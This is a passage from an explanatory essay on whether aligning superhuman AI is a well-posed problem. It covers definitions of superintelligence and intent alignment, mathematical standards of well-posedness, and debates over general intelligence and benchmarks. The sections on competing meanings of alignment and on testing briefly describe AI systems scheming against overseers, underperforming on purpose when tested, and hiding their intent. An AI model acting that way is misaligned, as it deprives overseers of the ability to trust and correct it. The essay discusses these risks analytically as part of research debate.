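# Objections that aligning superhuman AI is not a well-posed technical problem

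## What the alignment problem is, and what makes a problem well-posed

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what some person or group intends or values. It grew out of a worry about future machines that would exceed people at most intellectual work and so be hard for people to check, correct or switch off. Most of the public argument is about how hard the task is and how soon anyone will need a solution. A smaller group of critics raises a more basic objection, that "aligning superhuman AI" is not yet a properly stated problem. Some argue that "superhuman" picks out no single thing, others that safety belongs to the whole arrangement in which a system works, and still others that human values are too many and too changeable to give a target. Judging this objection requires a fair statement of the problem and a standard for when a problem is well-posed.

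### Superintelligence and intent alignment

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the late 1990s, his *How Long Before Superintelligence?* described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science, and he left open what kind of machine this would be. Wikipedia quotes a later version, in which the intellect greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest", and on the website Edge he wrote of "every significant cognitive domain". He needs a hedge like "practically" because some tasks have a ceiling, so that even perfect play at noughts and crosses only draws against a careful person. The chess program Fritz, Wikipedia's example of something that falls short, plays superbly but can do nothing else.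 It is superhuman AI in the loose sense of exceeding people at a particular task, but it is nowhere near a superintelligence. Under any of Bostrom's wordings, someone still has to decide which domains count, and none of them specifies what goals the system would have.

In 2018, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed that an AI is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He calls this intent alignment. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, he described the bad case as a system that works at cross purposes to humanity.

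The word "trying" makes the definition narrow. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. By Christiano's definition the assistant is aligned, because its motive is right and only its information is wrong. More knowledge would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Alignment in this sense also does not include working out what is morally right; an aligned AI would try to find out what its operator wants, and might fail. Other researchers objected at the time that the narrow definition leads people to overlook urgent work, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation. Christiano replied that these are different problems and that he wanted to be able to discuss them separately. Some in the field now use "outcome alignment" for the broader aim of having the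 AI actually bring about what people want.

Christiano's influential definition of the alignment problem was openly provisional. He called it extremely imprecise and conceded much of what critics would later argue. It is unclear what it means for a trained network to have a motive, and one cannot simply infer the motive from the training objective. Evolution, for example, optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet few people organise their lives around it. He thought the phrase "what the operator wants" was even less clear, and he counted clarifying it as part of the alignment problem.

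The best-known method for aligning present-day chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers from a language model and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score each answer. In the usual version, equal scores mean that a person is equally likely to prefer either answer, and a two-point gap means a chance of about 88 per cent that the person would prefer the higher-scoring one. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. This method relies on people being able to tell a better answer from a worse one, which becomes harder as systems become more capable than the people judging them. OpenAI set up its Superalignment programme in 2023 with this difficulty in mind.

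### Three meanings of "alignment"

People who train chatbots to follow instructions and people who fear a machine takeover may both say they work on alignment. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, treat alignment as a relation between two things, so using the word requires saying what must be aligned and with what. They find three main accounts of this in the literature.

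| Meaning | What has to fit | What it has to fit | When a system is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | AI behaviour that one can measure locally | The developers' intentions | Its output falls short of the most competent output in some respect |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems in realistic use, with the people and institutions around them | A social or moral standard from outside | Its output, in context, creates or worsens undesirable trends in society |
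| Takeover avoidance | The target that a very advanced AI optimises for | Any target that does not lead to takeover | It optimises for undesirable effects in the real world |

The apple-buying assistant shows how much these differ. It fails at task reliability, because the operator has the wrong fruit, but it raises no concern about takeover. Intent alignment sounds like task reliability in everyday words, but it is much closer to takeover avoidance because Christiano is interested in motives. A recommender system that maximises clicks, exactly as its designers wished, succeeds at task reliability but fails at social judiciousness if its users end up addicted or polarised.

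Jha and colleagues claim that the three aims compete. Their main example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods with confidence. Reducing it gives the developer a more reliable product and exposes the public to less misinformation, but it also makes the model more competent. A system with hidden aims and a more accurate picture of its own situation could scheme better against the people who oversee it, or underperform on purpose when they test it. The improvement therefore counts as a loss for takeover avoidance unless specific countermeasures come with it. In a related case, developers train a model so that its written-out reasoning never looks objectionable, which improves its visible behaviour but may teach it to hide its intent.

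How much do these examples prove? Jha and colleagues argue from plausible mechanisms and offer no measurements, and they themselves list as an open research question how often work against hallucination raises the capabilities that scheming requires. The size of the conflict is therefore unknown. They also consider the reply that the aims mostly go together in practice. They grant that filtering training data can serve several aims at once, and that outside evaluation of models can too, but they point out that an auditor who looks for demographic bias is not thereby testing whether a model can copy itself to other computers. (The EU's AI Act, they note, does not separate these purposes in its provisions on auditing.)

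Their strongest conclusion is that no single ideal can unite the three meanings, since an intervention may advance one and set back another. They compare the relation to that between "red all over" and "green all over". This conclusion seems too strong. A bridge designer trades weight against strength, yet both are well defined. It does follow that "make this system aligned", with no further detail, is an instruction with no single best answer. Each of the three meanings could still define a well-posed problem of its own, depending on what one requires of a problem.

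### Existence, uniqueness and stability

The strictest requirements for a well-posed problem come from mathematics, where the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard introduced the idea in the early twentieth century. *Ill-posed problems*, an article in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, lists three conditions. A solution must exist for every set of data, it must be unique, and it must be stable, meaning that accurate enough data will keep the error in the solution within any chosen margin. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed.

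A shopper with some till receipts can run into all three failures. Say that she wants to know the price of a kilo of rice, x, and of a kilo of beans, y. One receipt, for a kilo of each, comes to 4.00, so x + y = 4. Prices of 2 and 2 would fit, and so would 1 and 3, so the answer is not unique. If a second receipt for the same purchase comes to 4.02, no fixed pair of prices fits both receipts and there is no solution at all. Now suppose instead that the second receipt is for one kilo of rice and 1.01 kilos of beans, again at 4.02. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves 0.01y = 0.02, and both prices come out at 2.00. But if the till had rounded up and printed 4.03, beans would cost 3.00 and rice 1.00. At 4.05 the price of rice would be minus 1.00. Each cent of error in the data moves each price by a hundred cents. (Strictly, the answer here still changes continuously, only a hundred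 times as fast as the data. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists such ill-conditioned systems among the ill-posed problems all the same.)

The shopper can rescue the calculation if she is willing to assume something that is not on the receipts. The Russian mathematician Andrey Tikhonov developed the general technique, regularization. Instead of insisting on an exact fit, she looks for prices that nearly fit the receipts and are also small, by minimising

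(x + y − 4)² + (x + 1.01y − b)² + 0.01(x² + y²),

where b is the second total. With b at 4.02 the answer is 1.990 for rice and 2.000 for beans. With b at 4.03 it is 1.990 and 2.005, and even at 4.05 it is only 1.990 and 2.015. The problem now has exactly one solution, and a stray cent hardly disturbs it.

The solution may still be wrong. If rice costs 1.00 and beans 3.00, the method will consistently return about 2.00 for each, because the extra term favours prices that are close together. The receipts give no evidence that they are. A shopper who knew from the shop's website that beans cost three times as much as rice could use that fact instead of the extra term and get 1.00 and 3.00 from the first receipt alone.

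There is also a limit to what better data can do. Where exact data would settle on one answer, Tikhonov's method approaches the true answer as the measurements improve, provided that one shrinks the penalty in step with the errors. Where even exact data leave many answers open, as the single receipt does, no gain in precision will choose among them. One can then ask for the solution nearest to some starting guess, but the starting guess is doing the choosing. Learning a person's values from behaviour may be a case of this second kind. (Not every such gap matters. In RLHF, one can add five points to every score without changing a single predicted choice, and developers just fix the zero by convention.)

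Hadamard was wrong to believe that any mathematical problem which corresponds to something physical must be well-posed. According to the publisher's description of the textbook *Inverse and Ill-posed Problems*, he dismissed ill-posed problems as physically meaningless and unworthy of serious researchers. But geophysicists who infer the mass underground from gravity at the surface face an ill-posed problem, and so does anyone who computes a rate of change from imprecise measurements. Kabanikhin (2008), in *Definitions and examples of inverse and ill-posed problems*, reports that many problems from several branches of classical mathematics are inverse or ill-posed. So a critic who shows that alignment breaks one of Hadamard's conditions has shown that somebody must add an assumption and defend it, which is not yet a reason to abandon the problem.

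### Problems with a test, and problems without a statement

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, used a more permissive standard in 1956. His paper *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* called a problem well-defined if there is a test that confirms any correct solution in a finite number of steps. The test may run forever on an incorrect one. Given such a test, a machine can in principle work through every candidate until one passes, although McCarthy compared this to searching for a proof by checking all possible English essays. If no solution exists, the search may never end. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the document that gave the field its name, uses the same criterion and requires the test to be mechanical.

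A problem can meet McCarthy's standard without meeting Hadamard's. A sudoku with two solutions is ill-posed by Hadamard's standard but well-defined by McCarthy's, since anyone can check a filled-in grid. McCarthy acknowledged that some worthwhile problems don't meet his standard, because they have only more or less satisfactory answers and there is no way to decide in reasonable time whether one could do better.

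McCarthy's test gives a mixed result when applied to alignment. Many instances of task reliability pass, because one can run the program a model wrote or have a bilingual reader check its translation. Takeover avoidance does much worse. Testers who catch a system scheming against its overseers have shown in finite time that it is misaligned, but good behaviour confirms very little, because a system hiding its aims would behave well too. McCarthy needed a test that confirms success, even if it never exposes failure, whereas behavioural tests for takeover avoidance can expose failure but do little to confirm success. To get further, researchers must either find evidence about what happens inside a model or settle for stand-ins. Jha and colleagues describe one such stand-in, the preferences that present-day models appear to have, and recommend giving it its own name so that nobody mistakes it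 for the final goal.

Some problems lack even an agreed statement. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, called the problems of social policy "wicked", in the sense of unruly. A city that wants less street crime has to decide whether its problem is policing, jobs or housing, and each choice largely determines the remedy. Planners cannot first agree on a definitive formulation and then solve it. Rittel and Webber argued that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good, and that policies "cannot be meaningfully correct or false". They allowed that talk of optimal solutions can make sense if one first imposes severe qualifications. This is roughly Tikhonov's remedy applied to politics, except that citizens may dispute the qualifications.

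Social judiciousness looks wicked almost by definition, since it measures a system against a standard on which people disagree. Takeover avoidance has a weaker claim to being wicked. As Jha and colleagues observe, almost no one wants an AI takeover, so people who set aside the aim of avoiding one mostly doubt that it is plausible, which is a dispute about facts. People can still disagree over values when deciding what counts as a takeover, for instance if humans gradually and willingly hand over decisions to machines.

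### Rejecting the framing, and three views that resemble it

People who think alignment is easy accept the problem as stated and expect ordinary engineering to solve it. People who think it is premature also accept the problem but dispute the timetable. Critics of the framing don't think more time or better technique would be enough, because in their view either nobody has said what would count as success or the problem as stated is about the wrong thing. It is rarely clear from a short dismissal which position someone holds. Jha and colleagues collect several dismissals, including "ridiculously overblown" from the AI researcher Yann LeCun and "nonsense" from the linguist Emily Bender, and either phrase could fit more than one of these positions.

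The view that alignment is unsolvable is the easiest to confuse with a rejection of the framing, partly because a problem without a solution is ill-posed under Hadamard's definition. In ordinary speech, being unsolvable is different from being ill-posed. Squaring the circle with ruler and compass is a clear task, which is why Ferdinand von Lindemann could prove in 1882 that it is impossible. The same applies to values. If a theorem shows that no method of combining many people's rankings can meet a certain list of requirements, those requirements must have been stated exactly, and the natural response is to ask which of them to give up. A critic who says that no such list could express what people want from AI is making a different claim, which no theorem about the list will settle.

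The objections also differ in what evidence bears on them. Rapid gains in AI capabilities count against calling the problem premature, and a long run of failed methods counts against calling it easy. Neither does much to answer a critic who doubts that "superhuman" has a definite meaning, but defenders can reply by specifying the tasks and how far beyond people the system must be. Critics who say that safety does not reside in the model are disputing what has to fit, and the record of how actual systems have failed is relevant to that dispute. Objections from human values concern what the system has to fit. The variety of values threatens uniqueness and changes in them threaten stability, so in both cases a defender will have to name the added assumption and say who is entitled to make it.

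## Kelly and LeCun: whether intelligence has a single scale

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves open which domains count. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, raised a more basic objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website, The Technium. He called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, arguing that intelligence is not a single dimension. If he is right, there is no fact about whether a system is superhuman, and therefore no fact about which systems the alignment problem covers.

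Kelly objects to a graph in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that treats intelligence as a single line, like loudness in decibels, with a small animal near one end and a genius further along. Anyone who accepts the line can easily imagine a machine further along still. Kelly likens this to the old ladder of evolution, on which fish lead up to reptiles and reptiles to mammals. He prefers the biologist David Hillis's diagram, a disk with every living species on its rim, because bacteria and humans have equally long histories of successful reproduction. He asks whether anyone could rank eight animals by intelligence, among them an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. No measurement does this. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is dim in most other respects, and a pocket calculator is similarly uneven.

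He adds an argument from engineering. Designers cannot optimise everything at once, so a mind that does everything will do nothing as well as a specialist. Machines as a class have long outrun and outlifted people, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything he or she does, and Kelly expects AI to go the same way, with hundreds of "extra-human" kinds of mind and no superhuman one. The rest of the essay is about what AI could achieve. He thinks that human-like thought needs human-like tissue, that every dimension of intelligence has a ceiling, and that a clever machine would still have to wait for slow experiments. (That last point is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that power matters more than intelligence.)

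Kelly's closing concessions conflict with his opening claim that superhuman AI is a meaningless idea. He says that he could be wrong, that someone might yet discover a universal metric for intelligence, and that the probability of "some kind of AI singularity" is small but greater than zero, like that of a catastrophic asteroid. He also agrees with those who want to engineer friendly AIs whose values match ours. A meaningless idea can't have a probability, so by the end he is treating superhuman AI as a clear idea that will probably never come true. An unlikely problem can still be clearly stated, so only his opening claim bears on whether alignment is well-posed.

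### Beating people without a scale

To test this with a small example, suppose intelligence consists of three abilities, people score 5 on each, and there are two AI systems to compare with them.

| | Ability A | Ability B | Ability C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lopsided system | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Even system | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Kelly is right about the lopsided system. Whether it is smarter than people has no answer until somebody chooses the weights and the units. If A and B share the remaining weight equally, the system comes out ahead when ability C carries less than four sevenths of the total, about 57 per cent, and behind when C carries more. With equal weights, the system wins by 20 points to 15. But if C is regraded so that the system's 2 stays a 2 and people's 5 becomes a 20, people win by 30 to 20, even though the ranking on C is unchanged.

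The even system, by contrast, beats people on A, B and C, so it comes out ahead whatever positive weights one picks. Regrading an ability doesn't change this as long as the new grades keep the old order. Mathematicians call this relation dominance. It requires a separate comparison for each ability but no common scale, so intelligence can have many dimensions while "smarter than humans" still has a definite meaning.

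Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post published soon after the essay appeared, made this reply. It uses the example of a centre fielder in baseball, who has to run, throw, judge pitches, and hit both accurately and with power. The job has many dimensions, yet every centre fielder in the major leagues is vastly better at it than the blogger, because each of them is better at every component. The post also observes that all five of Kelly's theses could be true and superintelligence could still exist, since a machine needn't be human-like or unlimited to outperform people. If intelligence has many dimensions, machines would overtake people in one respect after another rather than all at once.

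One reader's comment under the post points out that people roughly agree on which skills a centre fielder needs but have no agreed list of the components of intelligence. A defender can avoid part of this difficulty by comparing performance on tasks, such as proving theorems or running a company, which can be listed without a theory of the mind. But someone still has to decide which tasks to include. If the list includes finding buried acorns, no human is better than a squirrel at every task on it. Most people would still call themselves smarter than squirrels, which suggests that in ordinary speech "smarter" means something like "better at nearly everything that counts", with room for argument over what counts. Bostrom's "practically every field" is similarly loose. Borderline cases therefore remain unclear, but a system far ahead of people on every task on anybody's list would not be one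 of them.

For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether the lopsided system is superhuman overall. It is plainly superhuman at A and B. A mathematician checking its proofs wants to know whether it is better at proofs than she is, and its weakness at C doesn't make them easier to check. RLHF's weakness, its reliance on human judges, likewise appears task by task.

### Whether AI abilities rise together

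Dominance is possible in principle but may still be unlikely. Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of beating people at each of twenty abilities. It will beat them at all twenty only about 12 per cent of the time if the abilities vary independently, but 90 per cent of the time if they are perfectly correlated. Kelly's prediction that no one entity will do everything better than us therefore depends on how strongly abilities are correlated. Researchers can investigate this using benchmarks, the standard sets of questions and tasks on which they test AI models.

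The method comes from psychology, where Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a single "general intelligence", or g, as the reason. Analysts now look for the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance, or spread in scores among test-takers. If one sum captures nearly all the variance, a single number is enough to closely approximate a person's scores on all the tests. In human samples, the best such sum, called the general factor, typically captures 40 to 50 per cent of the variance.

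Figures for language models tend to be higher. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the share at 66 per cent. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent, based on 156 models and ten benchmarks. The highest figure is from Krakauer (2026), who found in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that one component explained 90 per cent of the variance among 19 models on five tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and coding.

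Part of this pattern arises because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, which produces strong correlations in any collection that spans several years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that models released far apart in time will rank in much the same order on almost any test. When Krakauer subtracted a straight-line time trend from each benchmark, his figure fell from 90 per cent to 77 per cent.

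The choice of tests matters as well. Ilić and Gignac suspected that their own figure was too high because their benchmarks were too much alike, and they declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence", a title they would reserve for ability across both verbal and spatial tests. On a more varied collection, which included computer use and the interpretation of images, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the largest component takes only about half of the variance. (Many scores were missing there, and the analysts filled the gaps with estimates from similar cases.)

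These percentages also contain less information than they appear to. If every pair among k tests has the same correlation r, the largest component takes a share of

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

With the time trend removed, Krakauer's five tests have an average correlation of 0.71. For that average, the formula gives 77 per cent, the same share he reports, so the share is nearly a restatement of the average correlation. Five uncorrelated tests would still give 20 per cent.

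Krakauer believes the general factor is weakening. It explained 92 per cent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 and only 77 per cent among those released in the following six months, which he attributes to laboratories starting to specialise. But each figure is based on seven models, and his statistical tests could not confirm that a second factor had appeared. He also reports that most of the correlations turn negative once he removes the general factor, and concludes that a gain in one ability comes at the expense of another. This gives little support to Kelly's engineering argument, because the negative correlations are mostly an effect of how he removes the factor. His general factor weights the five tests almost equally, so the remainders must add up to nearly zero for each model, and five numbers that add up to zero must be negatively correlated on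 average. If they vary by equal amounts, the average correlation is exactly −0.25, and Krakauer's is −0.24.

In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that a strong common factor in test scores is not a sign of one underlying ability, as Spearman thought it was. He supports this with a simulation adapted from the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, who published the idea in 1914. Shalizi made up 2,766 independent abilities and gave random amounts of each to 1,000 imaginary people. He then made up eleven tests, each of which adds together a random selection from a pool of 500 shared abilities, plus some abilities that no other test uses. The tests correlate because they use many of the same abilities, even though no general ability is involved. For example, his first test draws on 478 of the shared abilities and his second on 326, so they should have about 312 in common.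 The tests contain 506 and 388 abilities altogether, so the expected correlation between them is 312 / √(506 × 388), or about 0.70.

When Shalizi ran an ordinary factor analysis on the eleven scores, a single factor captured 48 per cent of the variance, and the data passed a standard check on whether one factor is enough. He admits that this figure was high, since the average over a thousand repetitions was 29 per cent. He argues that his simulation removes the main evidence that one ability drives most mental performance, though that may still be true.

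Shalizi's example gives Kelly only limited support. Kelly's argument requires abilities to be separate in a way that prevents one system from leading on all of them. Shalizi's imaginary people have thousands of separate abilities, yet their test scores still rise and fall together. The cause of that correlation doesn't affect whether a system outperforms people on a list of tasks.

The question matters more for predicting how a system will do on untested tasks. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance everywhere and developers can only raise that ability, from a "contingent" world, in which models have many unrelated abilities and developers work on all of them because customers want models that do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either. As slight evidence for the contingent world, Epoch AI offers the second-largest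 component in its data, which is borderline significant and is associated with being good at agentic tasks and bad at vision and mathematics. A colleague of the analyst immediately recognised this as a description of Claude, the model family of Anthropic, which had concentrated on coding agents. In a deep world, one might expect a model so good at coding to be equally good at mathematics. In a contingent world, an AI could exceed people on every benchmark and still have weaknesses wherever its developers had not worked to improve it, so superhuman test scores would be weak evidence of superhuman ability in general.

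Epoch has nevertheless built a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a number for capability and each benchmark a number for difficulty. The method uses a logistic curve to predict from these two numbers how well a model will do on a benchmark. The predictions fit well, but Epoch chose the form of the curve, and that choice fixes the distances on the scale. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. This is the shopper's situation again, except that an added assumption makes the answer unique. The order of the models mostly doesn't depend on that assumption, but whether intelligence is growing exponentially does, so Kelly's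 complaint that nobody had a suitable metric still has force on that question.

A one-number scale also assumes that the better model is better at everything, apart from noise. Two of the leading models of September 2026 don't fit this assumption. In the results published with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the new model beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 97.6 per cent to 87.8 on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and by 57.9 to 55.8 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. Fable leads by 65.0 to 57.2 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, with tools allowed. Averaging doesn't settle the order either. OpenAI lists Fable ahead by 65.7 to 61.2 on one version of the Intelligence Index, a composite score from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Within days, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a tie at 53 on a newer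 version.

So neither model dominates the other, but either could still dominate people. Two centre fielders may each have something the other lacks and still both be far better than the Princeton blogger. One should expect close rivals to each be better at something. A table that compares models only with each other does not show how they compare with people.

A single scale is much harder to defend for safety than for capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and finds that one factor fits badly, explaining only 47 per cent of the variance, and that a good fit requires three. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, agree closely (a correlation of 0.89). But models that score well on them tend to score badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model will answer harmless requests that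 only look dangerous (correlations of around −0.7). Ranking models by overall safety therefore requires deciding how much weight to give each kind of test.

### The case against general intelligence

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv, 2026) denies that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way. It argues that evolution fitted people to the tasks that kept their ancestors alive, and that people mistake these tasks for the full range because they cannot perceive what they are unable to do. The paper's example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player of all time. Measured against a modern chess program, he is not good at chess, only much better than other humans, who are bad at it.

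They therefore argue that "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, is the wrong goal for the field. In their view, a useful definition must set a goal that is feasible in theory, be internally consistent (so that anything called general really is general), and allow progress towards the goal to be assessed. They examine well-known definitions and find a fault in each. They reject those of Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), the AI researcher François Chollet, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), and OpenAI's charter, among others.

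| Proposed goal | Source | Fault, according to Goldfeder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Hendrycks and colleagues | Not consistent, because human cognition is not general |
| Acquire new skills efficiently over a range of tasks | Chollet | Not consistent, because he grants that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense |
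| Achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Legg and Hutter | Not feasible, because the range takes in everything computable |
| Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | Not assessable, because the list of tasks keeps growing |

The charge of inconsistency is mostly about the word "general", and what Hendrycks and colleagues describe would be the same without it. They take ten areas of ability from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' standard classification of human abilities, and give each a tenth of the marks, with full marks standing for AGI. A system that was perfect in nine areas and scored nothing in the tenth would get 90 per cent. A critic could fairly say that this figure depends on the weights, but the threshold for AGI doesn't, because full marks require reaching the standard in every area. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint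 that this is all semantics, and answer that the wording of a field's final goal is extremely important, since a false idea of generality can lead researchers to aim at copying humans when they could aim higher. That may be good advice about research, but it gives no reason to think that "as capable as a well-educated adult" fails to describe anything.

(OpenAI's sentence appears twice in their table, once credited to a different paper, and it is "not assessable" in one row and "not consistent" in the other. They do say that a definition can have several faults and that they list one for each.)

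### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues rely on mathematics for the charge of infeasibility. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that any two search methods that never look in the same place twice do equally well after the same number of looks, averaged over every possible problem with each problem counted equally. Wolpert had already proved a similar result for learning from examples.

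For example, suppose each of three days is either wet or dry, which makes eight possible histories. One forecaster always predicts that the third day will be like the second, and a rival always predicts the opposite. If all eight histories count equally, each forecaster is right in four. Now suppose the weather never changes more than once. That rules out wet-dry-wet and dry-wet-dry, and in the remaining six histories the first forecaster is right four times and the rival twice. The first forecaster now does better because its method suits the pattern in the weather, even though neither forecaster has become cleverer.

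So the theorem shows that no method is best when every conceivable world is equally likely, and nearly all of those worlds are patternless noise. It doesn't rule out a system that is better than people at all the tasks that arise in this world, where objects persist and causes repeat. The theorem also assumes that the methods being compared get the same number of looks. If one searcher checks a hundred places and another checks only the first ten of them, the first will do at least as well on every problem. An AI with more memory, data or computing time than a person is in the first searcher's position, so the theorem doesn't apply to a comparison between them.

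The paper has a more practical version of the argument. Given finite energy, a system that takes on more tasks has less for each, so an AI that folds both proteins and laundry should be worse at folding proteins than one that does nothing else. This may well be true, and the paper cites cases of "negative transfer", where training on one task damages performance on another. But the argument compares AIs with each other, and a generalist could be worse than the specialist AI in every field and still better than every human in all of them. The paper also makes an exception for a generalist that "internally recovers specialization" by sending each problem to a specialised part of itself, as several large models already do. If those parts are superhuman, so is the system as a whole, which is what matters to anyone concerned with controlling it.

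### Legg and Hutter's measure

The definition that Goldfeder and colleagues call infeasible is also the most serious attempt at a universal scale. Legg and Hutter proposed to score an agent π by the formula

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ. An environment here is anything that responds to the agent's actions and pays out rewards, such as a maze or a market. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the environment, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. The no-free-lunch theorem has no hold on this measure, because the formula does not count all worlds equally and strongly favours simple ones. Nor is it much of an objection that no finite agent could do well everywhere. The formula gives a score to every agent,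 good or bad, in the way that a thermometer doesn't require anything to be infinitely hot. As Legg and Hutter acknowledged, turning it into a practical test is harder, and no algorithm can compute K in general.

A worse difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Suppose one agent is perfect in a certain maze and useless in a certain auction, and another is the reverse. On a machine where the maze takes 2 bits to write down and the auction takes 12, the maze has a weight of 1/4 and the auction 1/4096, so the maze expert looks about a thousand times more intelligent. A machine with a built-in command for auctions could reverse this. The choice of machine matters here because weight depends exponentially on program length, so shortening a program by ten bits multiplies its weight by 1,024. For many other purposes theorists can ignore the choice, because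 changing machines alters program lengths by no more than a fixed amount.

Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed in 2015, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, that any computable way of behaving, however foolish, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum for some choice of machine. AIXI, the theoretical agent that Hutter had designed to be optimal, can score close to the minimum if it is designed around one machine and tested with another. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. This clearly supports Kelly's side of the argument, because the best candidate for the universal metric he thought might be discovered depends on an arbitrary choice.

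Every weight in the formula is positive, so an agent that does at least as well as another in all environments, and better in some, gets the higher score whichever machine is chosen. The arbitrary choice of machine can change the ranking only when each agent does better than the other in some environments.

### Hassabis and Musk's reply

LeCun argued that human intelligence is not general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disputed this on X in December 2025, and Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. As Goldfeder and colleagues report it, their objection is that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. On their view, the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealised computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and no one claims that it performs well in all computable environments at once.

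Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have neither kind of generality. Even if brains are approximately equivalent to Turing machines, which they think is far from obvious, real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

Both sides seem to be right, but neither point helps. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory would be general in Hassabis's sense, so that property hardly explains what is special about people. Nor does it distinguish people to say that they can handle only a sliver of possible problems. There are 2^1024 ways to assign a yes or no answer to every possible ten-bit question, a number with more than 300 digits, and anything made of atoms can deal with only a minute fraction of the possibilities for slightly longer questions. By that standard a superintelligence would be a narrow specialist too. The dispute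 is about which idealisation deserves the word "general", and a system could be far more capable than people under either.

### A superhuman goal under another name

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Their abstract describes a system that can learn to exceed humans "at anything important that we can do" and can also fill gaps where humans are incapable. The formal definition later in the paper is broader, covering any task humans can do, whether or not it is important, and useful tasks outside the human range. They propose measuring progress by how fast a system acquires new skills.

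This means outperforming people, with time allowed for learning. A system that met the formal definition could become better than humans at research, persuasion, planning and computer security, because humans can do all of those tasks. Apart from the time it needs to learn, it would satisfy Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, and the usual question of how to make it pursue what people intend would arise. The paper's case for specialisation may affect how such a system would be built. Its authors expect many modules and would be surprised by a single uniform network. But they have not shown that "superhuman" is incoherent, and they use the word in the name of their own goal.

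They also have to choose how to weight different tasks. They leave open how to decide which tasks have utility, mentioning economic value and agreement in society as candidates, and they call the question largely independent of their argument. That is hard to accept, because they reject other definitions for being impossible to assess. If one system learns chess in an hour and plumbing in a year, and another does the opposite, we can't use speed of learning to judge which is more intelligent without first deciding how much each skill matters.

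However, measuring speed of learning raises a problem for anyone judging whether a system is safe. A developer who tests a model before release learns what it can do at that time. If the system keeps learning after release, it will exceed its overseers on more tasks while they are using it. A good statement of the alignment problem for such a system would have to specify which tasks it covers, by what margin the system exceeds people at them, and how soon the list of tasks could change.

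## Mitchell: whether a superintelligence could fail to do what people mean

In Bostrom's best-known scenario, someone gives a superintelligent machine the goal of making as many paper clips as possible, and it takes over the world's resources to make them, killing everyone in the process. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that a machine could be intelligent enough to do this and still not understand what the person meant. She argued this in *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, published in Quanta Magazine in December 2022, and concluded that without a better understanding of intelligence "we cannot even define the problem".

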